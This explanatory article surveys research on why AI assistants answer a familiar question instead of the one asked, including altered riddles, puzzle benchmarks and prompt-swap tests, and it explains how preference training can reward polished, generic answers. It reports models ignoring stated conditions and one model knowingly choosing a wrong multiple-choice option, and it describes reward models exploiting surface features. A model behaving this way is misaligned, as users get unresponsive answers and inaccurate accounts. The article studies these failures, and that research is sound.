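Models have more to keep track of in a long conversation. In *NC-Bench* (2026), a test of conversational skills, some users corrected their own request partway through. Models tended to keep asking for details they already had instead of carrying out the corrected request. The lowest scores were 35% for a Qwen model and 55% for a Llama model, each with about three billion parameters. The models behind the main commercial assistants are far larger, so these scores are a poor guide to what most users see.

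In the same benchmark, models often rephrased something when a user asked them to repeat it. Scores on this task ranged from 5% to 75% in the part of the test with complex requests. Every model scored 100% in that part on incremental requests, which build on an earlier one, so the models could use earlier turns in at least some cases. All the scores in this part are multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 examples of each kind of request.

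In a related test, Shi and colleagues checked whether a model uses preferences it has been told about. GPT-4 summarised what each dissatisfied user had wanted, such as short and direct answers, and a model then answered the original prompt with that summary in its system instructions. GPT-4 compared this answer with one written without the summary, using the user's preferences as a checklist. The answer written with the summary won more than 70% of the time when GPT-4 wrote it, but only about half the time when Phi 3, Qwen 2 or Llama 3 did.

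So knowing the user's wishes often didn't visibly improve the answers of those three smaller models. The remaining half includes ties, so it isn't the share of preferences the models ignored. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the judge was only moderately reliable. It agreed with people on 57% of such comparisons, while people agreed with each other on 63%.

### Plausible rates by type of task

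The last column of this table gives a range for how often models could be ignoring requests, given each measurement. This range is often much wider than the measurement itself.

| Type of task | What researchers measured | Range for ignored requests |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat, 2023–24 (Shi and colleagues) | "Ignored" complaints | 0.4% to 6% of follow-up messages, plus cases where nobody complained |
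| Everyday use, 2026 (*MonitrLLM*) | Any observed failure, 23% of conversations | Up to 23% of conversations |
| Agents on projects, 2026 (*Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*) | Unanswered requests, 15% of replies | Up to 15% of replies |
| Emotional support (Gueorguieva and colleagues) | Shared short template, 62% to 92% of model replies | No estimate |
| Data analysis (Dutta and colleagues) | Missed instructions or unintended actions, 27% to 61% of conversations | Up to 61% for explicit instructions, no estimate for boilerplate |
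| Corrected requests, small models (*NC-Bench*) | Failed tests, 45% and 65% for the two weakest models named | Up to 65% for models of this size |

Based on these results, current assistants could be ignoring anywhere from under 1% to about 20% of everyday questions. The lower end assumes that current models are at least as responsive as those of 2023 and that most ignored users complain. The upper end assumes that nearly every failure in *MonitrLLM* was an ignored request, which is unlikely because some were factual errors. A few percent seems the most reasonable guess. Microsoft's annotators gave 2.3% of responses the bottom grade for relevance, which is in that range, though their prompts were not a sample of ordinary use. Error rates on altered puzzles are often far higher, but those puzzles are chosen because they are likely to trigger a familiar answer, and few people write to an assistant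 with that aim.

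## Why do models answer a familiar question instead of the one asked?

Models often answer a familiar question because its wording nearly always led to the same answer in their training text. Suppose a famous riddle appears a thousand times in that text, always with the same last word and the same solution. Because the last word never varies, a network trained to predict the next word can ignore it and still get the solution right every time. If a user later changes that word, the network may still give the old solution because the rest of the riddle is the same.

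The near-miss answer about the "offline" printer could arise in the same way. A user whose printer has never joined the network may describe the problem in almost the same words as the many people whose connected printer shows as offline, but the few words that differ determine which answer is right. This explanation doesn't depend on a reward model, although later stages of training can strengthen or weaken the effect.

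### One altered riddle in full

A cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. How is this possible? One night after Sunday is Monday, so the story contradicts itself if "Sunday" means the day both times. The answer is that Sunday is his horse's name.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes one word in a riddle about a cowboy who rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer to the original is that Sunday is his horse. In the changed version he rides out on Monday, which is the next day, so there is no puzzle to solve. A model that still replies "Sunday is his horse" has answered the original riddle instead of the new one.

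Researchers paired 30 riddles from the internet with versions in which they had changed a few words. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every riddle ten times. On average, they got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered versions. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the answer relied on a trick that the riddle no longer contained. The 100 people in the study did better on the altered versions, getting 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the originals.

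To check whether memorisation was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76).

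The comparison with people is not quite fair, however. The analysis left out the few trials in which people already knew the riddle, so the people had no familiar answer to give. They also had unlimited time, whereas the models had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation, without a reasoning mode. People who know the cowboy riddle by heart might also say "the horse" if they had to answer at once.

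Gemini 3.1 Pro, a recent model, did much better than the rest, averaging 91% across both kinds of riddle. Even if it solved every original, it must have solved about 82% of the altered ones, so it did at least as well on those as the people did. Like every other model, it still did significantly worse on the altered riddles than on the originals.

### Altered puzzles and mathematics problems

Similar drops occur with harder material, though the older studies tested older models. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 149 variants of 25 well-known logic puzzles, each variant with a new correct answer. In one original puzzle, a dog crosses a river without using the bridge and without getting wet, because the river is frozen. The variant is set on a hot day with heavy rain, so there can be no ice and any fur would get wet. The intended answer seems to be that the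 dog is bald. Because such open questions allow other answers, the researchers also rewrote 43 variants to narrow the choice, in this case to a frozen river or a bald dog.

The paper tested eleven models and describes their accuracy on the original puzzles as near-perfect. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 did best at 59.7%, GPT-4o scored 29.5%, and the weakest small open model scored 22.1%. The paper also states that models do worse than people on the variants, but the "human" accuracy in its chart comes from people grading the models' answers, not from people solving the puzzles.

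Jang and colleagues, who named "reasoning rigidity", built a set called ReasoningTrap from mathematics problems and puzzles. A language model wrote five altered versions of each of 220 mathematics problems, taken from the AIME (an American school competition) and the hardest level of MATH500, a standard test. A second model and a human expert then removed versions that were contradictory or unsolvable, or that kept the old answer, leaving only 84. One of these states that *z* is a positive real number, but reasoning models treat it as a complex number, as in the original. The other 80 items in the set are simplified versions of ten famous puzzles, including the infertile rabbits.

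*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses problems closer to primary-school level. Annotators collected 158 simple text problems in Chinese and changed a phrase in each so that the old method no longer applied. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. Accuracy fell by an average of 52 percentage points across all the models.

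| Study | Who answered | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fascendini and colleagues | Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Fascendini and colleagues | People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | o3 | "near-perfect" | 59.7% |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | GPT-4o | "near-perfect" | 29.5% |
| Jang and colleagues, AIME | Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 72.8% | 29.6% |
| Jang and colleagues, MATH500 | Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 85.5% | 30.6% |
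| Yan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% |
| Yan and colleagues | OpenAI's o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% |

The altered items are often easier than the originals, so difficulty is a poor explanation for most of these drops. Some of the drop may come from flawed items, though, because an altered problem can have a second defensible reading that its author missed, and a model that takes that reading gets no credit. Fascendini and colleagues found enough of these cases that they changed their main scoring to accept any answer that logically solved the riddle.

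### Does reasoning help?

Writing out its working before it answers can help a model detect a changed word, but it can also lead the model to dismiss the change. Jang and colleagues found the second effect in most of their comparisons. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the simplified puzzles fell from 67.7% to 37.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 73.3% to 52.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66% either way.

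When Qwen3-32B answered a puzzle wrongly, it had usually recognized the changed condition, such as the rabbits being infertile, but then ignored it. A language model checked the opening paragraphs of each attempt to judge whether the reasoning reflected the stated conditions. It did in 96% of Qwen3-32B's attempts, but only 38% of those attempts ended in the right answer.

The researchers looked for where this happened in the mathematics problems by measuring whether each paragraph of working was closer in meaning to the solution of the original problem or the altered one. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then fell sharply. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the working drifted further towards the original solution as it got longer.

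Cutting Qwen3-32B's working short and making it answer after 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) raised its accuracy on altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 51.5%. However, its accuracy on the original problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%.

Other studies disagree about the effect of reasoning. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that o3, a reasoning model, solved 48 variants that GPT-4o did not, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 did not. Yan and colleagues found almost no difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 25.1% on altered problems with reasoning and 26.8% without. The Qwen3-32B comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better than the o3 comparison because it tests one model with reasoning on and off, whereas o3 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways. But all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the most recent models in *The Riddle Riddle* ran without reasoning,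 so it is still unclear how the newest models do on altered puzzles when they can reason first.

### When the pattern comes from the conversation

A pattern can also become familiar within a single conversation. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests whether models follow an instruction when the assistant's earlier turns show a conflicting pattern. In the simplest case, the user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". One to 50 questions follow, each with the reply "EU", which the researchers wrote but presented as the model's own. The user then asks a new question, and the model either follows the instruction or continues the pattern.

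The experiment tested 13 models on 16 instructions. When the reply was a fixed word or sentence, models followed the instruction in 27% of trials on average, ranging from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. After only three earlier turns, seven of the 13 models had fallen to 50% or less. General ability did not predict these scores.

Models kept to the instruction better when it set a real task, such as translating each question into Russian after a run of translations into French. The average was then 43%, with a range of 4% to 70%. A follow-up with three models suggests that this was because the earlier replies were more varied, not because the task made the models read each question. Sorting questions into "science" or "humanities" also requires reading them, yet models gave up this instruction about as easily as an instruction to give a fixed reply. When the task was to write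 a few sentences about a set topic, whatever the question was, they kept to it at least as well as to the real tasks. Unlike a run of identical replies, a run of different sentences has no single wording that a model can easily copy.

The content of the instruction also mattered, at least for some models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to say something true or friendly to its training ("I love being helpful") 87% of the time, but followed the reverse instructions only 6% of the time. Reasoning helped both models that the researchers tested with it, raising GPT-5.2 from 17% to 64% on fixed replies and from 57% to 92% on tasks. Hermes-4 70B sometimes reached the instructed reply in its reasoning but then gave the other one.

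Camassa and Shiller acknowledge that the setting is artificial. A user who has let 50 wrong replies pass without complaint may also seem to have changed their mind, so continuing the pattern is sometimes reasonable. Still, the experiment separates the effect of a repeated pattern from that of a famous puzzle, because no model has memorised "EU" as the answer to every question. An assistant that has already sent three generic lists may be more likely to send a fourth for the same reason, but Camassa and Shiller didn't test that.

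### How fine-tuning can weaken the use of supplied text

Instruction fine-tuning teaches a model to do what users ask, but it can also make the model worse at using the text they supply. In *On the Loss of Context-Awareness in General Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long passage about something else and asked models to retrieve it. In their example, the hidden sentence was that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. Most of the eight open models they tested made more errors after instruction fine-tuning than before.

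The fine-tuned models still had the ability. They receive a conversation with markers showing which words come from the user and which from the assistant. When the researchers removed these markers, errors fell again, in some cases below the level before fine-tuning. The markers also changed the models' attention, which is how much weight each earlier word gets when a model produces the next one. They shifted weight from the user's words to the assistant's.

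Changing those weights by hand recovered part of the loss. The chat version of Llama 2 13B retrieved 92.1% of the key words with the markers, 93.8% when the researchers also increased the weight on the user's text, and 95.8% with no markers at all. The same change slightly lowered its score on questions that required arithmetic with facts from a passage, from 46.2% to 45.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect the training data. Few of the conversations in common fine-tuning sets depend on text from the user, so a model may learn that its own knowledge is usually enough. (They also tried marking the examples that do depend on such text, which belongs with the changes to training.)

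These are small effects in old models, and finding a sentence is much easier than adapting advice to a person's situation. But the proposed cause would also apply to the router list. If most training questions about networks come without a history of failed attempts, training gives a model few chances to learn to use such a history.

*Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) followed four small models through successive training stages to see which kinds of supplied text they learn to use. The researchers gave the models passages along with questions. Many passages contradicted what the models already knew, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the passage. The researchers then measured how well features of a passage, such as its length, predicted whether the model would use it.

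During instruction fine-tuning, the models came to favour passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question, but their accuracy did not improve. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to use ease of reading as a shortcut for judging relevance. Preference training largely removed these tendencies in the smallest Llama model, but in a larger one it strengthened the tendency to favour passages that repeat the question's words. The larger model had trained on different data, in which the preferred answers shared more words with the question than the rejected ones did (0.192 against 0.161, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap). In the smaller model's data, the two figures were almost equal. The last stage of training, which rewards answers that a program can check, mostly left the models' tendencies unchanged.

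The link to the preference data is inferred from a few models, and it was weaker on a task that involved checking claims. If the link holds more widely, a long, rambling account of a printer problem may influence the answer less than a tidy one, even when the rambling one contains the better clue.

### Cognitive inertia

Fine-tuning also teaches models what a good answer usually looks like. The people who write example answers normally make them correct, well formatted and easy to read, and models then have difficulty when a user wants something else. *Inverse IFEval* calls this "cognitive inertia". Its 1,012 questions ask for things the examples rarely contain, such as code without comments, advice without lists or paragraph breaks, and deliberate spelling mistakes. One question asks for five answers, only one of them correct, and a model called Doubao got all five right.

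The most relevant questions imitate standard exercises. In one, two friends run along a 400-metre path at different speeds until they reach the end, and the question is how far each ran. Both ran 400 metres, so the speeds don't matter. Another question gives a car's weight as 1,500 kg, adds its speed, drag and frontal area, and then asks for the weight. Claude Opus 4 set up the equations of motion and arrived at about 91 kg. On the English questions of this type, models scored between 38% and 71%.

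Sometimes a model notices a fault in a question but answers it as posed anyway. In one multiple-choice problem, a cup full of water weighs 150 grams, and 100 grams after two-thirds of the water is poured out. The water and the cup must each weigh 75 grams, but the options are 25, 35, 45 and 55. Claude Opus 4 worked out 75, remarked that the problem might be faulty, and chose 45 as a reasonable middle value.

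The benchmark gives some support to the idea that models fail out of habit rather than lack of ability. When the researchers took the best of 32 attempts at each question, four of the five models tested this way scored close to 90 or above. The link to fine-tuning examples is less certain because it rests on the researchers' experience of how annotators work, not on an experiment that changed the examples. A model may also refuse to give wrong answers because its developers trained it to be truthful, which is usually a good thing. The researchers compare their questions to an IQ test, whose problems are not useful in themselves.

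### Could the model be correcting a typing error?

A model that answers the original cowboy riddle when given an altered version may have processed the words correctly but treated the change as a mistake. Similarly, if somebody asks how to connect a printer to their "wife", a good assistant explains how to connect it to the wifi. A mistake is plausible in the riddle because far more people know the original version, and "How is this possible?" is an odd question about a man who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday.

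Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in models' reasoning, including "input distrust", in which a model attributes an unusual condition to a typing or translation error. In one case, a model treated the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Nobody types that sentence by accident, so models can correct a request without good reason to think it contains a mistake.

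Correction is probably not the main cause, because telling models that the wording is deliberate doesn't remove most of the errors. When Yan and colleagues told models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and should be taken literally, scores on altered problems rose by only about five points on average, compared with the original drop of 52. OpenAI's o1 gained more than most, going from 29.9% to 41.0%. It reached only 49.4% even when it also saw the original problem and its solution as an example, which makes a slip much less likely.

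The guarantee also lowered scores on the original problems by about three points on average, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's score fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. Some models became too literal. When a problem asked whether a game was fair, they questioned the definition of "fair" instead of answering.

Jang and colleagues got a somewhat larger gain from similar notes. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, depending on the wording of the note, but was still far below its 72.8% on the originals. So suspected typing errors probably explain some of the failures but not most. These tests would underestimate how often a model is correcting the user if it rejects the guarantee, as the Tower of Hanoi case shows it may. They could also overestimate it, because a note about literal meaning may make a model read more carefully.

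The memory test in *The Riddle Riddle* can't show whether models are reciting a memorized answer or correcting what they take to be the user's slip, because a model must know the original riddle to do either. A better test would vary how plausible a slip is while keeping the rest of the riddle the same. One version would change only "Sunday" to "Monday". Another would add that the cowboy left the day after he arrived and that the riddle deliberately differs from the famous one. Errors should nearly disappear in the second version if models are correcting slips, but many should remain if they are reciting, because most of the wording is still familiar. The models' written reasoning would also help, since a model that is correcting the user should often mention the odd word before ignoring it.

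A third version could keep the logic but replace the cowboy with someone else, such as a plumber who starts a job on Tuesday and finishes on Wednesday. A correct answer would show that the model can do the reasoning, but it wouldn't separate the two explanations, because without a famous original the model has nothing to recite or correct.

An assistant may answer the familiar question because it treats the changed word as the user's mistake or because it overlooks the change. In the first case, it can state its assumption ("I assume you mean the riddle where he leaves on Sunday") so that the user can correct it. It can't give that warning if it has overlooked the change.

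## How can preference training reward an answer that ignores the request?

A reward model learns from comparisons between two answers, and it can often predict which one the rater chose without using the prompt. For example, if polished answers win most comparisons, a reward model that scores only polish will get most of them right. The language model then learns to write polished answers, whether or not they respond to the request.

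### Learning from comparisons

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two answers a and b, the reward model produces the scores r(x, a) and r(x, b). The predicted chance that a rater prefers a is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. If the rater chose a, the loss for that pair is

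loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

and training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss as small as possible. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and approaches zero as the chosen answer's lead grows.

Preference training uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding the same amount to every answer's score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The method therefore cannot record that both answers were bad. If both answers tell the user to restart the router again, the rater still picks one, and training raises its score relative to the other.

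### Why the answers alone can be enough

Suppose a reward model ignores the prompt and gives each answer a fixed score, s(a). Its loss falls whenever the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one, just as it would for a model that uses the prompt. Ignoring the prompt fails only if the data contain the same answers under different prompts and the preferred answer changes with the prompt.

The router list and the short answer about the printer could form such a pair. A rater might prefer the list if the user wrote only "my printer won't connect, help", and the short answer if the user had described the working laptop. Let g be the list's score minus the short answer's score. A scorer that reads only the answers gives the same g for both requests, so its two losses are −log σ(g) and −log σ(−g). Their sum is smallest when g = 0, so the scorer can do no better than guess which answer the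 rater preferred.

Mao and colleagues point out that the number of possible answers is so large that different examples in a preference dataset typically contain different pairs of answers. If no answer appears twice, a scorer that uses only the answer could in principle fit every label by giving each chosen answer 3 and each rejected answer −3. Each chosen answer would then score 6 points higher than the rejected one, and the loss would fall from 0.69 to about 0.002.

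Memorising the training pairs wouldn't help a reward model with new pairs, but learning a simple feature of the answers can. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, give the example of a dataset in which the longer answer wins 80% of the time, so a model that only counts words can get 80% of the labels right. Its lowest possible loss is 0.50, which it reaches by scoring the longer answer 1.39 higher. To get a lower loss, the reward model has to use something else, which could be the request.

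Mao and colleagues trained a small reward model, with about a billion parameters, on data with this imbalance. The part of its score that didn't depend on the prompt quickly came to favour longer answers. This pushed the score in the wrong direction on pairs where the shorter answer had been preferred.

They also added contradictory pairs to another dataset by copying half of its pairs, reversing the labels, and adding a sentence to each copied prompt asking for the longest or shortest possible answer, whichever justified the reversal. Only a model that used the prompt could fit both versions perfectly. With ordinary training, however, the prompt-free part of the reward still dominated. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% after training on the original pairs alone. A small model may therefore fail to learn to use the prompt even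 when it can't fit the data perfectly without it.

### Both answers are usually on topic

The two answers in a pair normally come from the same prompt, so both are on topic. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason why a reward model may learn to ignore the prompt. A simplified score makes the problem visible:

r(x, y) = q(y) + w · m(x, y)

Here q(y) is the polish of answer y, m(x, y) is 1 if the answer is on topic and 0 if it isn't, and w is the weight on being on topic. When both answers are on topic, the lead is

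[q(a) + w] − [q(b) + w] = q(a) − q(b)

The weight w cancels, so the loss is the same whether w is 10, 0 or −10, and minimizing the loss does not change w. With w = 0, a well-written bread recipe would score as highly as well-written printer advice in reply to a question about a printer.

Staying on topic is a much lower standard than responding to the request, though. A reward model can learn about responsiveness from a pair such as the router list and the short printer answer if raters choose the short one. But it may instead learn to reward the names of settings and menus, which specific answers tend to include, without checking them against the request. It would then correctly rank the short answer above the router list, but it would also give a high score to the near-miss answer about clearing the print queue.

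Liu and colleagues prove that the labels can't distinguish a clue from the quality it accompanies if the two always rise and fall together. Suppose polish and responsiveness always rise by the same amount. Then a score of "twice the responsiveness" and a score of "responsiveness plus polish" make identical predictions on every training pair. The scores differ only when an answer has one quality without the other, as in the router list. Real data contain such exceptions, so a large enough dataset could in theory distinguish the two scores.

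A preference label also doesn't record the rater's reason. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, reproduce a pair from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. A user who had asked for pranks with a pen complained that some of the suggestions had nothing to do with pens. The preferred reply insisted that they all did. The rejected reply offered a new pen prank that was confused and crude. The rater may have disliked the prank without approving of how the other reply dismissed the complaint. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that, given this ambiguity, reward models rely on patterns across many pairs, which makes visible features such as style, politeness and detail easier to learn. In mathematics, for example, they may reward a detailed solution instead of a correct one.

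### A worked example

Suppose a reward model measures only polish. It gives the router list 2.0 and a plainly written but specific answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 0.82, so the model predicts that the router list would win 82% of the time.

If the rater chooses the specific answer, the loss for this pair is 1.70, compared with 0.20 if the rater chooses the list. The higher loss strongly corrects the mistake, but training also has to fit every other pair. If answers with this much extra polish win 82% of comparisons across the dataset, a scorer that uses only polish minimizes its average loss by giving them a lead of 1.5. That average is 0.48, well below the 0.69 from guessing, even though the scorer ranks 18% of pairs wrongly, including the printer question.

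### How the reward changes the answers

In the next stage, the language model learns to write answers that score highly. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data. The size of the penalty depends on a number called β. If π_ref(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty is

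π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, and the probabilities still have to add up to 1.

Suppose that 20% of the starting model's answers to a prompt are generic, and that these score 1 point higher than the rest. With β = 0.5, the odds of a generic answer are multiplied by exp(1/0.5), or 7.39. They rise from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 1.85, so 65% of answers are now generic. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and a larger shift.

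| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of generic answers, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 29% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 93% |

The formula also explains why answers stay on topic even if the reward ignores the prompt completely. Suppose the starting model has a one in a billion chance of answering the printer question with a bread recipe. The same factor of 7.39 raises that to about seven in a billion at most. The starting model keeps the answers about printers and networks, and the reward makes the more polished ones more likely. The likely result is a fluent, on-topic and generic answer.

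These figures describe the ideal end point, and actual training only approximates it.

### Length and structure

Raters favour longer answers, but often only slightly. *A Long Way To Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that the preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7% of pairs that people had labelled for a question-answering system, and in 59.6% of pairs ranked by votes on technical forums. In HH-RLHF, Oprea and Bâra found that preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

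Reward models can turn a slight tendency into a strong one. In the question-answering data, the correlation between answer length and the reward model's score was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation. After training with that reward model, the language model's average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length and so ignored the prompt. In three settings, the resulting models beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for models trained with the ordinary reward models. Language models imitating human raters made these comparisons, and they may favour length themselves. Longer answers can also be more informative, so a preference for length isn't necessarily a mistake. Training also changed more than length, because picking the longest of eight answers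 from the starting model worked less well. The experiment used a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023, so the numbers may not apply to current assistants.

Structure has a larger effect on raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset behind many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list or similar formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. For answers with technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

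Even a moderate preference like this can greatly change a model's answers. A scorer that tracked only structure would learn to score structured answers 0.64 higher than unstructured ones, which corresponds to preferring them 65.5% of the time. Training a model against that scorer with β = 0.5 would raise its share of structured answers from 20% to 47%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested these features one at a time. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority view with the scores of four reward models. On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices, which means people slightly disliked them, and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

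Of these features, vagueness is the closest to a generic answer. In the paper's example, a vague answer about exercise says that it "supports health, and enhances well-being", while the specific version explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers the risk of diabetes. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness, generally because they favoured the vague answer more than people did. They disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs that tested structure. So people also prefer lists, but much of the reward models' preference for vagueness seems to arise in training.

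### Typical wording

Raters may also favour wording that is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this "typicality bias" and connect it to psychological research showing that people tend to like text that is easy to process. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. The researchers then measured how probable each answer was according to a base model, and modelled the reward as

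r(x, y) = true usefulness + α · log π_ref(y|x)

A positive α means that raters give extra credit for typical text. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

Substituting this reward into the formula for the best trade-off raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, which is 2 when α and β are equal. Suppose a generic answer starts with a probability of 2% and an equally useful specific answer with 0.4%. With a power of 2, the generic answer goes from five times as likely as the specific one to 25 times as likely, only because it was more familiar to begin with.

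This reward depends on the prompt, because it measures how typical an answer is for that prompt. A reward model could read the whole message about the printer and still score highly the advice that usually follows such messages, including the restart. Making it read the request more closely would not necessarily solve that problem.

The estimate of α may be too high, since equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or relevance, and unusual text is sometimes worse. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that text quality falls when wording is either very improbable or very predictable. It also finds that training after the base stage makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Models now supply many preference labels, and this result suggests that their bias toward predictable writing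 doesn't grow much just because their own writing has become more typical.

### Training on half an answer

A reward model can learn most of what it needs from the start of each answer. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both answers in every training pair to the same percentage of their length and trained reward models on the shortened answers. The table gives the models' overall accuracy on RewardBench.

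| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP (answers written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Half of each answer was about as useful as the whole, and in the RLHFlow data it was more useful. The pattern also held for answers written by people, so it isn't just a by-product of how language models write. Training a language model directly on the shortened pairs gave a length-adjusted win rate of 25.2%, compared with 24.9% for the full answers.

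Accuracy changed more on some categories than in the totals. When the answers in the Skywork data were cut to 40% of their length, accuracy on reasoning rose from 70% to 81%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 81% to 70%. On UltraFeedback's own ratings for following instructions, accuracy was 91% with full or half answers, 86% with answers cut to 40% and 69% with answers cut to 10%. The later parts of an answer therefore contain some useful information, including evidence of whether it did what the user asked.

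The experiment doesn't show that reward models or raters neglect the request, because Qi and colleagues shortened only the answers and left the prompts whole. Responsive answers often differ from generic ones at the beginning. An opening such as "Since your laptop gets online, the problem is probably the printer" shows that the assistant has used the user's details. But the opening also reveals tone, confidence and formatting, and the accuracy figures don't show which of these features the reward model used.

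The result does suggest how a poor answer could get a high score. It could open by mentioning the working laptop and then give the standard router list. If the reward depends mainly on the opening, the useless steps that follow will lower its score only slightly. People may have a similar bias. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where users compare chatbots, warns that the early part of an answer can influence votes too much, and that style and response speed may also affect them.

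### Raters do read the request

The derivation proves that a reward model can lower its loss while ignoring the prompt, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Reward models usually start as language models that already process prompts, and using the prompt lowers the loss further whenever raters have favored responsive answers.

Raters often consider the request when they compare answers. For four of the five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues told their raters to read the user's question before choosing and to justify each choice in writing. Labels from less careful raters also seem to contain some information about relevance. When Oprea and Bâra added a measure of similarity in meaning between prompt and answer to a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, the model's accuracy rose from 72% to 77%. The original model already received the prompt as text, so it had apparently not learned all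 it could about relevance from the labels.

That gain is hard to interpret, however. Adding length alone raised accuracy to 75%, even though preferred and rejected answers in this dataset are almost equally long, so part of each improvement may come from other changes to the model. Similarity in meaning is also a weak measure of responsiveness, because the router list is about as similar to the user's message as a good answer is. Mao and colleagues tested one reward model more directly by keeping the answers and changing the prompt, and the score differences stayed centred on their original values.

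## Do reward models take the request into account?

Reward models usually score an answer lower when it is paired with an unrelated request instead of the one it was written for. They are less reliable when the two requests are similar. That case matters more here because a response that ignores context is still on topic and misses only the details.

In the easy case, Mao and colleagues found stable score differences. A later test of six reward models seems to conflict with this finding, but both results can be right because they measure different things.

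### Two prompt-swap experiments

Mao and colleagues tested a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on pairs of answers from two datasets in its training data. For each pair, they computed the gap, which is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. They then replaced the prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset and computed the gap again. The new gaps still centred on the original values.

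Mao and colleagues expect such a model to make serious mistakes on new prompts. The swap alone doesn't prove this, because a random prompt usually makes both answers irrelevant. If the new prompt asks how to bake bread, two answers about a printer are both useless, and it is unclear which should score higher. But the gap in scores must come mostly from the answers, because it remains with almost any prompt.

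*Poolwise* applies the swap to one answer at a time. Six public reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored each of 1,038 answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset under its own prompt, four prompts drawn at random, and three related prompts that asked for something else. The table gives the average drop in score, in standard deviations of each model's ordinary scores.

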